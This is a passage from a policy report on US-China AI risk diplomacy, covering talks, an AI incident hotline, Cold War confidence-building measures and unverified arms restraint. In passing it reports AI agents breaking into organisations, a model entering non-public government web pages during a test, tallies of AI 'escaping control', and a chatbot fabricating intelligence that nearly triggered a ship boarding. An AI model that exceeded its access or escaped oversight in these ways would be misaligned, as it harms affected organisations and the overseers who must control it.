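American advice gives China some grounds for this suspicion. CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023) recommended that Washington constrain China's progress in military AI, stay at the cutting edge, and negotiate with China to reduce the risks. These aims may be compatible, but a Chinese official who read all three could reasonably conclude that the negotiations were part of the competition. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came close to confirming this in May 2026. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing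 AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reported that he did not think there would be talks on AI if China were leading. It also reported that he expected to build in American practices and values and then "roll those out to the world".

Timing also makes it harder to agree on limits. Vaynman and Volpe observe that China seems unwilling to consider arms control until it has caught up with the United States. If they are right, and the United States will negotiate only while it is ahead, the two countries will never be willing to agree at the same time.

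Both suspicions are weakest when a measure has no effect on who is ahead. Showing officers the raw radar data would not require either country to give up chips or research. Bessent similarly said that the agreement Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen, to involve people in military decisions that use AI, has "nothing to do with competition" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters report in AsiaOne, 2026). Joint work on testing frontier models is harder to separate from the race. The leading country fears tests that delay a model's release, and a good test may also teach the trailing country how to build a better model.

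### Geneva, May 2024

The first official talks between the two governments on AI risks ran into these suspicions. Biden and Xi agreed to the talks in November 2023, and the delegations met in Geneva for one day, on 14 May 2024. Diplomats from the Foreign Ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side, and officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American one. American officials said beforehand that they would not negotiate over US technology controls.

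Afterwards the Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese said they had protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement. In August they agreed to hold a second round "at an appropriate time", but it had not taken place when Biden left office in January 2025.

The Geneva talks may have helped Biden and Xi agree in November 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, though neither government has shown how the talks contributed. The agreement's narrow scope also suggests why the broader talks stalled. It did not involve chip exports, whereas China had good reason to bring them up in a general discussion of AI. The United States could have listened to China's complaint about its export controls while refusing to discuss them. But by 2024 the controls were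 central to its China policy, and a second meeting would probably have begun with the same argument.

### AI in the trade talks

When the talks resumed in 2026, economic officials led them. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's Commerce Ministry saying that the two sides held their first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". The ministry was referring to trade talks in the United States in September, where Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation. Bessent's Treasury led for the Americans.

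Later that month, Trump and Xi made the dialogue a standing one. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical, but the White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council calls it the "AI Dialogue". Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI of any kind, not only for systems that surpass people, so someone who reads only the American text could easily misunderstand what the talks cover.

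The two governments also divide responsibility differently. The arms-control department that handles much of China's AI diplomacy has no single American counterpart. In Washington, the State Department deals with international declarations, the Commerce Department controls chip exports, and the Pentagon decides how its forces use AI. The contrast is only partial, though, because China's arms-control department did not lead the Chinese side in 2024 or 2026.

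Putting AI into trade talks has advantages. Trade officials meet often, have their leaders' attention and can offer something in return. The arrangement has also survived one serious test. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese entities rent in data centres abroad. Three days later Trump and Xi still met and, by Bessent's account, reached their understanding on military AI.

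But trade negotiators need quick results, which are hard to get on AI. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, quotes the consultant George Chen, who says that farm trade is easier to advance than AI or chip controls. The US-China trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. If it collapsed, either government could suspend the AI dialogue in protest, even though the risk of an accident would be at least as high as before.

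It is also unclear whether anyone in these talks could speak for the armed forces. The Commerce Ministry's account of the September round names no defence officials, although some may have attended. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. These are separate items, and different officials may run them. If an American naval drone malfunctioned near Taiwan, each group might expect the other to deal with it.

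Even the understanding on military AI lacks military detail. Bessent, who announced it on the business channel CNBC, first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" and then spoke of "major" operations. A military lawyer would have asked which he meant, because the first wording covers an AI system that picks out a single truck and the second probably does not.

One remedy, which CNAS recommended in 2023, is to make military AI a fundamental part of talks with China on nuclear weapons and strategic stability. Those talks would involve people who understand warning systems, but they too are easily disrupted. China suspended its arms-control talks with the United States in July 2024 to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. A simpler step would be for each government to add a few officers to the existing dialogue and permit them to discuss hypothetical cases.

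### What companies know and governments may not

Even well-chosen officials can discuss only the failures they have heard about. In both countries, companies build the most advanced models and usually see new kinds of failure first. Outsiders learned of the 2026 break-ins by AI agents largely because OpenAI and Anthropic chose to disclose them. A company may keep quiet about a similar incident because it fears lawsuits, new rules or its competitors. An American company has another reason to do so if its government might pass the details to China.

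The American government's relations with these companies are also uneven. In May, Bessent called Google, OpenAI and Anthropic "very good partners" in preparing for more powerful models, although the Pentagon had already declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A Chinese negotiator might reasonably ask whether an American promise about AI would bind the companies that have to carry it out.

Chinese officials can demand more from their companies. Remler points to a 2017 law that requires all organisations to cooperate with the state's intelligence work, and argues that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political space to refuse the party. This should help Beijing keep its promises, but it also means American engineers have to assume that anything they tell a Chinese laboratory could reach the People's Liberation Army. The information officials demand may also be inaccurate, because an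 engineer who expects punishment may hide a failure.

Governments could rely less on voluntary disclosure by requiring companies to report serious incidents to an office that can judge what a rival needs to know. A 2025 California law requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents, but the reports go to the state's emergency services office, which has no role in talks with China.

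## Hotlines and warnings about AI incidents

When one country's AI damages something in another, the government responsible may want to explain before the other government responds. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about such incidents. Neither had to give up weapons or let in inspectors, so the agreement avoids the main obstacle to arms control. The channel could still fail if nobody answers, or if the person who answers doesn't believe the message.

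### How confidence-building measures work

A hotline is a confidence-building measure, a step that rivals take to reduce secrecy and misreading without limiting their forces. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that it is most useful to judge the US-China agreement as a confidence-building measure. The agreement is not arms control, because it does not restrain either country's AI, change the balance of power between them, or provide any means of verification or enforcement.

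Limits on missiles and advance notice of missile tests reduce the risk of war in different ways. A limit reduces the damage a government could do if it chose to attack. Advance notice does not make the missile less dangerous, but it gives a radar crew that sees a launch at the announced time a harmless explanation. Notices help only when neither side wants a war, because a government planning an attack could announce a test as cover. They become more useful with practice, since a crew that has watched two hundred tests go as announced has some reason to believe the next announcement.

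Some Chinese experts object that crisis lines with the United States are like seat belts for a reckless driver, because they make American patrols near China safer to continue. Similarly, a commander who expects to resolve any accident with a phone call may give a cyber agent too much freedom. This risk justifies keeping other precautions, but it is a weak reason to refuse a hotline, since accidents will happen without one too.

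### Four Cold War agreements

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American staff took about twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Nikita Khrushchev. To save time, Khrushchev later had the Soviet acceptance of a deal broadcast by radio. Over the next 25 years, the United States and the Soviet Union signed four agreements to make communication faster and accidents less dangerous.

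| Agreement | What the two countries agreed to do |
|---|---|
| Hotline memorandum, 1963 | Keep a permanent line for written messages between the two capitals, for use in emergencies |
| Accidents agreement, 1971 | Notify each other at once if an unexplained incident might involve a nuclear detonation, or if missile-warning systems detect unidentified objects or signs of interference, and the event could risk nuclear war. Announce missile tests that fly beyond national territory towards the other country |
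| Incidents at Sea agreement, 1972 | Keep warships and aircraft at a safe distance, signal manoeuvres, stop simulating attacks on each other's ships, and review incidents every year |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers agreement, 1987 | Staff an office in each capital around the clock to exchange notices, such as those of missile launches |

Lonergan defines confidence-building measures as voluntary and non-binding, which fits the 2026 arrangement better than these four signed agreements. But none of the four limited the size of either country's forces. The naval agreement came closest to arms control because it restricted what captains could do with their ships.

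The best evidence for the hotline comes from the Six-Day War of 1967. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were only going to investigate, and Kosygin passed this on to Egypt, which may have prevented a misunderstanding. Two days later, the hotline also let Kosygin deliver a threat faster, when he warned of military action if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria. Johnson then moved the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast.

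By American estimates, serious incidents between the American and Soviet navies fell after the naval agreement, from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 in the year to June 1983. The Soviet navy was sailing more widely by then, so a lack of encounters doesn't explain the fall. Better relations in the 1970s might explain part of it, though the navies kept holding their annual reviews after relations worsened. The agreement did not stop deliberate confrontation. In 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in a dispute over territorial waters.

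The risk reduction centres have mostly carried routine messages, including more than 25,000 under New START. No one can count the wars they prevented, but the daily traffic gave the staff practice and showed that the equipment worked. Operators of the 1963 hotline also practised by sending each other hourly test messages, often passages of literature.

A warning also has to reach the people who watch for attacks. Norway told Russia in advance about a research rocket it launched in January 1995, but the message did not reach the radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before anyone established that the rocket was no threat.

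### What Washington and Beijing agreed

American officials proposed an AI incident alert system to Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September 2026. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that they kept chip export controls out of the proposal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named AI agents that escape control as one of the main risks, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). By the end of that week, Xi Jinping had completed a state visit to Washington and the two governments had published eight points of agreement. Caixin's *中美达成八点成果共识 同意建立人工智能事件的沟通渠道* (2026) reports that they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

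The two governments' texts both announce a bilateral communication channel, for "SI incidents" in one and "AI incidents" in the other. Their other differences are small. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that the two countries "established" the dialogue, with the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese State Council's version, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* presents alongside it, says the two sides agreed "on the establishment" of the dialogue, with the next exchange "in November 2026".

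The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). China's texts give no sign of this. *Urgent* (2026), the announcement from the state news agency Xinhua, uses "AI" throughout. When the two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi also used "AI", while Trump spoke of "super intelligence", according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026).

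The difference is harmless in a speech. But suppose a simple program for blocking intruders malfunctions and cuts off a Chinese computer. The program is AI in the broad sense, but few engineers would call it superintelligent. An American duty officer who took the English text literally might decide that the malfunction was not an "SI incident" and send no warning. A short list of examples, agreed in both languages, would prevent this.

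The two governments also want different things from the wider dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026)). Two days after the texts appeared, China's Foreign Ministry said it was willing to keep talking to the United States but wanted the UN to have the central role in governing AI (Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026)). The two governments can still use a hotline to warn each other about an accident without agreeing on who should write the rules.

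### A Chinese cargo ship

A near miss in the spring of 2026 may have made the channel seem more urgent. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, retells a CNN report published two days before the New York talks. During the war with Iran, an intelligence analyst in US special operations used a chatbot to examine a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapon parts to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces assembled to board the ship. At the last moment, a senior analyst reread the report and found that it had no basis, and commanders called off the operation.

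CNN cited four sources, the Pentagon declined to comment, and China's Foreign Ministry said it was not aware of the matter. Neither government has linked the incident to the channel, so the evidence for a connection is the timing. If the account is right, a person prevented the boarding by doubting the software, much as people doubted the warnings in the false alarms of 1979 and 1983.

It is less clear that a hotline would have helped. If American officials had asked Beijing what the ship was carrying, Beijing would have denied the accusation whether or not it was true. China could have offered something more convincing than a denial, such as an inspection at the next port. If troops had already boarded, a call to explain the mistake might have kept Chinese warships away.

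The case also shows that a hotline is likely to miss mistakes that a government catches in time. China apparently learned of the near miss from the press. A government has little reason to tell a rival about such a mistake, although both could learn the most from these cases. It will probably report only failures that the other side has already noticed or is about to notice.

### What happened in November

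Bessent described the plan in more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* reports that he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and to include exchanging methods for testing advanced models. He said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and he confirmed the plan for a direct line on which either government could warn the other.

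It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that the governments had announced no separate date for it. Trump and Xi discussed AI two days later, but Xiong's account does not mention a dialogue session or the opening of the channel. According to AsiaOne's report, Bessent's interview the next day dealt with human involvement in military decisions instead. The promised exchange may have consisted only of the leaders' conversation. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

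The governments have also not said publicly what would count as an incident. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics during a test, according to EconoTimes. The incident crossed a border, but nobody would have mistaken it for an act of war. Such events are too common for governments to report them all. According to Huxiu, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the London think tank that had pressed Britain on extreme risks, recorded 306 cases of AI escaping control in July alone, or about ten a day. Officers who received that many warnings would soon stop reading them carefully.

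Huxiu adds that the two sides have not settled who decides whether an incident is serious. If each country decides for itself, it can keep quiet about its own failures, but if one country decides for both, the other will see the channel as a way to demand explanations.

Staffing is also uncertain. Huxiu reports that no Chinese body has clearly taken responsibility for the hotline. The governments also have not said what either side should do after an alert, such as whether to acknowledge it, stop the system, or explain the cause later.

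### A disrupted warning network, minute by minute

AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the kind of accident in which a channel would matter most. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University warns that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack. The table gives an invented example in which the channel is open and both ends have staff on duty.

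| Minute | In the United States | In China |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI software protecting a navy logistics network detects an intruder, traces it to a server in China and floods the server with traffic. Its orders allow this without approval. | Criminals have hijacked the server. It also relays data from two early-warning radars. |
| 2 | Nobody has noticed anything unusual. | The radar data disappears from the warning centre's screens. |
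| 4 | The software takes the backup connection for the intruder returning, and floods that too. | Engineers see that the traffic comes from abroad and report a cyberattack. |
| 6 | An operator reads the log and tells a superior that the software has attacked a foreign machine. | A general considers sending mobile missile launchers out of their bases. |
| 9 | A duty officer sends a warning through the channel, and the operator switches the software off. | A duty officer passes the warning to the general. |
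| 12 | The duty officer reports that an investigation has begun. | The radar data returns and shows no missiles. |

The general has little time, because a missile fired from a nearby submarine at minute 0 could land before minute 15. Sending out the launchers would protect them, but American satellites might see them move, and American officers who knew nothing about the server would wonder why.

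If the warning gives the server's address and the time the flooding began, Chinese engineers can match these to their own records and confirm that it concerns the same event. The general also learns that the American government knows about the problem and claims to be stopping it. The Chinese side can then check the prediction that the flooding is about to end. Jiang suggests that a government could report an AI operation as accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation, and at minute 9 "still under investigation" will usually be the honest answer.

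The warning could not prove that nobody had ordered the attack or that no other attack was under way. Even the American duty officer might not know whether either was true. If a secret cyber unit was operating in another Chinese network that night, the officer could unknowingly send a false message.

A warning should only partly reassure the general. Suppose he thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the disruption is the start of a deliberate attack. Suppose also that the Americans would send a warning within ten minutes 80 per cent of the time after an accident, and would send a false one 40 per cent of the time if they were attacking, to gain a few minutes. A warning then lowers the chance of an attack from 10 to about 5 per cent. If no warning comes in that time, the chance rises to 25 per cent. Opening a channel therefore has a drawback, because once it exists, the lack of a warning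 makes an attack seem more likely.

A warning is more convincing if the sender also stops the flooding. Suppose the Americans would do both 70 per cent of the time after an accident, while an attacker would do both only 5 per cent of the time, because it wants the radars to stay blind. If the warning comes and the data returns, the chance of an attack falls below 1 per cent. These percentages are invented, but the reasoning holds for any similar figures. A government that wants its warnings believed should keep a way to switch its software off quickly, and the receiver should use the time a warning gives it to check other sensors.

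An attacker might use a hotline to send a false message that delays a response. A third country could also forge a message, perhaps with a cloned voice, to frighten or reassure one side. Written messages with encryption and codes are much harder to forge, and they give translators a text to check. It is harder to stop governments from using AI as an excuse. A government could deliberately probe its rival's networks and report an AI accident whenever the rival noticed. Requiring governments to explain the cause within, say, a month would make this harder to repeat, because the rival would stop accepting explanations after a few unconvincing ones.

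Questions can also give away secrets. If a Chinese officer asked why the United States had attacked a particular server, the question would reveal that the server was important. The officer could more safely ask about all hostile traffic since a certain time, without saying what it had disrupted.

### When nobody answers

In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing refused. In April 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy surveillance plane, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach anyone in authority on the Chinese side. Hotlines are meant to prevent such delays, so these two cases are serious evidence against relying on them.

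Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University blames the structure of the Chinese state. In its report on the experts' proposals, AsiaOne quotes her as writing that nobody in the Chinese system wants to communicate with the United States until the top leaders have decided on a response, which "may take days if not longer". Junior officers have no power to act on their own. This explanation fits both cases, but the refusal in 2023 was also a protest. China's defence ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a call. A state could end such a protest at once if silence became dangerous, but slow decision-making would keep it silent even if it wanted to talk.

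If Freeman is right, the channel would work better for warnings to China than for warnings from China. In the scenario, the American message can help even if Beijing never replies, as long as a duty officer passes it to the general. The officer doesn't need the leaders' permission to read it. But if a Chinese system malfunctioned and disrupted an American network, the Chinese officer who should send the warning would have to wait for approval, and the Americans would have to guess why they had heard nothing.

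A fast message might then look more suspicious than no message. Suppose that China would send a warning within ten minutes of an accident only 10 per cent of the time, but that an attacker, which could prepare its message in advance, would send a false one that quickly 40 per cent of the time. A prompt warning would raise the estimated probability that the incident was an attack from 10 to about 31 per cent. American officers who had read Freeman might reasonably distrust a Chinese message because it came so quickly.

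China could largely solve the problem of unanswered hotline messages by approving a few texts in advance. A duty officer would need authority to send only three or four of them, such as "we have received your message" or "one of our systems may be malfunctioning and we are investigating". The officer could send these without admitting fault or committing the leadership to anything. Hourly tests like those on the 1963 hotline would show whether somebody was on duty, and if every test was answered within five minutes, a rival would know that prompt replies were normal. The tests would not show how China would respond during a political quarrel like the one over the Chinese balloon in 2023.

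### How far the nuclear comparison holds

These proposals borrow heavily from the Cold War, and many researchers doubt that lessons about nuclear weapons apply to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works usually justify the comparison by the scale of the possible harm and because both technologies have civilian and military uses. They also point to large differences. AI is software that rivals can't easily count, it changes much faster, private companies lead its development, and no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has produced agreement on its dangers.

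Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful despite these differences, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence and stability, shows which approaches failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. One failed approach was the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. On one reading in the review, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The selection of works probably favours Hatz's conclusion, because it left out those that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth. The review also reports a more basic caution, that there has been only one nuclear age and it cannot be rerun with different policies.

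For hotlines, the comparison with nuclear weapons is strongest where people are involved. A general with ten minutes, partial information and a suspicious view of the other side faces much the same problem whether a faulty chip or a faulty AI model caused the incident. Several of the reviewed works also draw on nuclear history for ways to build transparency and confidence where states cannot verify limits. Hatz cites a proposal, based on accident reporting in nuclear power and aviation, that AI developers decide in advance which events they must report, but the two governments have not yet decided this for themselves.

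The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker because governments may know less about AI agents. In 1971 every American and Soviet nuclear weapon belonged to a government that knew roughly where it was. An AI agent may belong to a company, run on rented computers in a third country and go unnoticed by its victim, as happened in two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered. Each government on the hotline would therefore need fast reports from its own country's companies.

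A duty officer cannot always tell whether AI caused an incident. An officer whose screen goes blank can see what has stopped working, but may need days to learn whether a person, a program or a broken cable caused it. If the channel is open only for "AI incidents", the officer has to determine the cause before asking for help. The 1971 agreement avoided this problem by requiring each side to report signs of interference with warning systems if the interference could risk nuclear war, whatever its cause. China never joined that agreement, but Washington and Beijing could adopt the same rule for the new channel without first agreeing on what counts as AI.

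## Promises and restraint without verification

A hotline lets a government explain an accident after it has happened. Rivals could also promise not to use AI in the ways most likely to cause an accident, such as letting software decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, but neither could check whether the other kept its promise. The best-known precedents are the ban on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union broke on an enormous scale, and the nuclear withdrawals of 1991 and 1992, which both sides largely carried out.

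### When an unchecked promise is worth making

Unverified restraint takes several forms. In a unilateral renunciation, a state gives something up regardless of what its rivals do. With matched unilateral steps, one state acts and invites the other to follow, and either can stop if the other does not reciprocate. A joint statement records the governments' shared intention, usually in a sentence or two and without legal force. A treaty without inspection is legally binding, but its members have to rely on spies, satellites and defectors to learn whether others obey it.

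Whether a promise is worth making depends on how much a state loses if only the other side cheats. Suppose that, compared with no promise, a state gains 4 if both sides keep the promise and loses 1 if only it does. If p is the chance that the rival keeps the promise, making it is worthwhile when 4p is greater than 1 − p, so the state needs only a little more than 20 per cent confidence in its rival. If the state would lose 20 instead of 1, it needs more than 83 per cent. If it would be better off without the weapon anyway, it does not need to trust its rival at all.

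A promise also tells a government's own officers and engineers what not to build, which can prevent accidents even if the rival cheats.

### Nixon gives up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. Three months later he extended this to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. He asked the Soviet Union for nothing in return. The army destroyed its stocks between 1971 and 1973, and part of Fort Detrick, the programme's centre in Maryland, became a cancer research laboratory.

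Nixon gave up biological weapons even though they had worked in trials. In secret tests over the Pacific in the 1960s, aircraft sprayed germs that infected caged monkeys on boats downwind. But germs take days to make anyone ill and they drift with the wind, so a commander could not count on them in battle, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. The trials also suggested a reason to stop, since germ weapons are cheap and the United States had little to gain from showing poorer countries how to threaten it with them. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson was among those who pressed this argument on the White House.

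Nixon also had political reasons to renounce biological weapons. In 1968 thousands of sheep had died in Utah near an army test of nerve agent, and critics were attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Doing so could answer some of this criticism while letting him keep the tear gas and herbicides.

The United States therefore lost very little by renouncing biological weapons, even if the Soviet Union went on making them. This was true only because the United States had a nuclear arsenal, and a country without one might have valued biological weapons far more.

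Even in Nixon's government, not everyone obeyed the order. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful purpose, or weapons designed to deliver them. They may still work on vaccines and other defences, so whether a flask of anthrax is legal depends on what its owner intends. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking the promise can consult that member or complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia, China, the United States, Britain and France can each veto an investigation.

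The Soviet Union had long refused inspections on its territory. Western governments accepted a treaty without them largely because they had already decided they did not need the weapons.

The Soviet Union was one of three governments entrusted with the official documents of the Biological Weapons Convention. In about 1973, a year after signing, it began a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. Tens of thousands of people worked in the wider programme, which prepared to produce anthrax, plague and smallpox in large quantities. Some of them apparently believed that the United States had hidden its own programme rather than ended it, and it was hard to tell from Moscow whether the American stockpile had been destroyed.

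Western governments grasped the scale of the deception only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. They had missed a large clue in 1979, when anthrax leaked from a plant in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat, and several respected Western scientists found this plausible. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had been responsible. American and Russian researchers then mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

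### Declarations, visits and a failed protocol

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried three times to make up for its lack of inspections. They first agreed, in 1986, to exchange information every year about high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, and in 1991 they added defensive programmes and past offensive ones. In most years since, fewer than half of the members have filed a declaration, though recently a little over 100 of the nearly 190 members have. Nobody checks the declarations, and the Soviet Union filed them while hiding its weapons programme. But a declaration gives other governments something to compare with satellite images or a defector's account. Russia also used its 1992 declaration to admit that an offensive programme had existed.

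The second attempt was a series of visits. In January 1991 American and British specialists toured four Biopreparat sites, where they saw evidence of weapons work that their hosts denied. That December a Soviet team visited American sites. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, was on the team and had expected to find a secret weapons programme. He found disused buildings, concluded that there was no programme, and left for the United States the following year.

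In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to more visits, starting with non-military sites. The non-military visits took place in 1993 and 1994, but the three governments could not agree on rules for military laboratories. Russia insisted on equal access to Western sites, including commercial ones, and its visits to drug companies worried firms with trade secrets to protect. The process had stalled by about 1996, and the Russian military's main biological laboratories remained closed to foreign inspectors.

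The last attempt was a protocol that would have made declarations compulsory and allowed visits and investigations. After more than six years of negotiation, the chairman produced a text of about 200 pages. In July 2001 the United States rejected it, arguing that inspectors would not catch a determined cheater but would expose American biodefence work and company secrets. The same trade-off between inspection and security defeats many arms agreements. The negotiations ended without a protocol.

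Weeks later, *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built a small germ factory from commercial equipment and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet. Officials said the work was defensive and legal, but the United States had left the projects out of its annual declarations. If another country had done the same, American analysts would probably have suspected a weapons programme.

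### What the ban achieved

The Soviet programme was among the largest violations of an arms agreement in history, but the convention still had some value. No government now openly claims to have biological weapons or a right to them, and many countries have made them a crime under domestic law. When Pasechnik defected, American and British leaders could accuse Moscow of breaking the treaty, which gave them more leverage than objecting to a legal programme would have.

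It is harder to say how many countries the treaty has stopped from developing biological weapons. Britain and the United States gave up their offensive programmes before it existed, and most members probably never wanted one. South Africa ran a secret programme in the 1980s while it was a member, and Iraq, which had signed but not yet ratified, filled bombs and missile warheads with germs and toxins before the 1991 Gulf War. In recent years the US State Department has accused Russia and North Korea of keeping offensive programmes, which both deny.

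The treaty still looks worthwhile for the United States because the country had already decided not to build the weapons. The greater danger was that officials would treat the signature as proof of compliance and stop looking for violations. A promise about military AI could fail in the same way if it led a government to think it no longer needed to watch its rival.

### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991 and 1992

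In August 1991, hardliners tried to overthrow the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev. The coup failed, but it left the country, which had thousands of small nuclear weapons, at risk of breaking apart. The United States and the Soviet Union had just spent nine years negotiating START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, and a similar treaty on nuclear artillery shells and other short-range nuclear weapons would have taken far too long.

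On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced nuclear cuts and invited Gorbachev to match them. Gorbachev did so eight days later and added some of his own. Bush and Yeltsin announced further cuts in January 1992. These promises are known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

| Weapons | What Washington announced | What Moscow announced | What the other side could observe |
|---|---|---|---|
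| Nuclear artillery and short-range ground missiles | Bring them all home from abroad and destroy about 2,150 warheads | Destroy all such warheads, and nuclear mines | Some movements out of foreign bases, but not the destruction |
| Tactical weapons on ships and submarines | Remove them and destroy many | Remove them and, from 1992, destroy a third | Very little |
| Long-range bombers | Take them off alert | Keep them off alert, with their weapons in storage | A good deal, because satellites could photograph airfields |
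| Long-range missiles | Take 450 off alert early | Take 503 off alert | Little, until the missiles were dismantled under START |

By May 1992 Russia had brought home the tactical nuclear weapons from the other former Soviet republics. In July Bush announced that the United States had completed its own withdrawal of such weapons from foreign bases and ships. Destroying the warheads took much longer, and the United States did not finish destroying its nuclear artillery shells until 2003. Russia reported that it had done most of what it promised, but American officials doubted that it had destroyed every warhead for its ground forces. Outside analysts now estimate that Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000 tactical warheads, compared with well over 10,000 in 1991.

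The two sides removed thousands of weapons without inspections or a treaty, and faster than a treaty would have allowed. This was possible largely because the weapons had lost much of their value. American nuclear shells had been meant to stop Soviet tanks in Germany, and the Soviet army was going home. Moscow also had its own reasons to move warheads out of republics that were becoming independent. Some promises required little change, such as the Soviet promise to keep bombers off alert, since the bombers had not normally been on alert before.

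The two sides had not agreed on a starting number of weapons or exchanged detailed records, so neither could later prove how much the other had destroyed. Neither could stop the other from reversing its decision, either. Russia announced in 2023 that it had placed tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus, and the United States is developing a new nuclear cruise missile for its submarines.

### What governments have promised about AI and nuclear weapons

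The existing promises about AI are mostly joint statements, and their wording varies. In a paper submitted to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in July 2022, France, Britain and the United States promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Su and colleagues point out that the same paper promises leaders enough time to gather information and consider their options in a crisis. That promise doesn't mention AI, but it may be just as important, because a president with two minutes to decide has very little control over the decision. The United States dropped the human-control wording from its Political Declaration in 2023 because, Su and colleagues report, consultations with allies had suggested that the subject needed "much more discussion".

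On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". American and Chinese experts had already agreed on this principle in unofficial talks, according to a transcript from Brookings (2025), the Washington think tank that helped to organise them.

The 2024 wording is narrower because it covers only the decision. Suppose a president received an AI program's warning that 200 missiles were on their way and ordered a launch. Both governments could say the promise had been kept, even if the missiles did not exist. Under the 2022 wording, people would also have to control how the warning was produced. Even then, a government could claim that an officer who simply forwarded the program's report was in control.

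The next statement, in the Chinese account of Trump and Xi's September 2026 meeting, was broader and vaguer: "AI must be kept under human control". It does not mention nuclear weapons, and the link to the 2024 agreement is Lonergan's. Lonergan quotes only the plans for a dialogue and an incident channel from the American account. It would be much harder to say what breaks a promise about all AI than one about nuclear decisions, even though the broader promise may sound stronger.

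Several writers have suggested building on the nuclear pledge instead. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) proposed that Trump and Xi extend it to other nuclear powers and have their governments work out how to implement and verify it. CNAS (2026) recommended in May that Trump reaffirm human control and move talks on AI in nuclear operations to working-level experts. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. Perry World House notes that governments have not yet formally committed to renouncing AI launch decisions.

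### Votes at the United Nations

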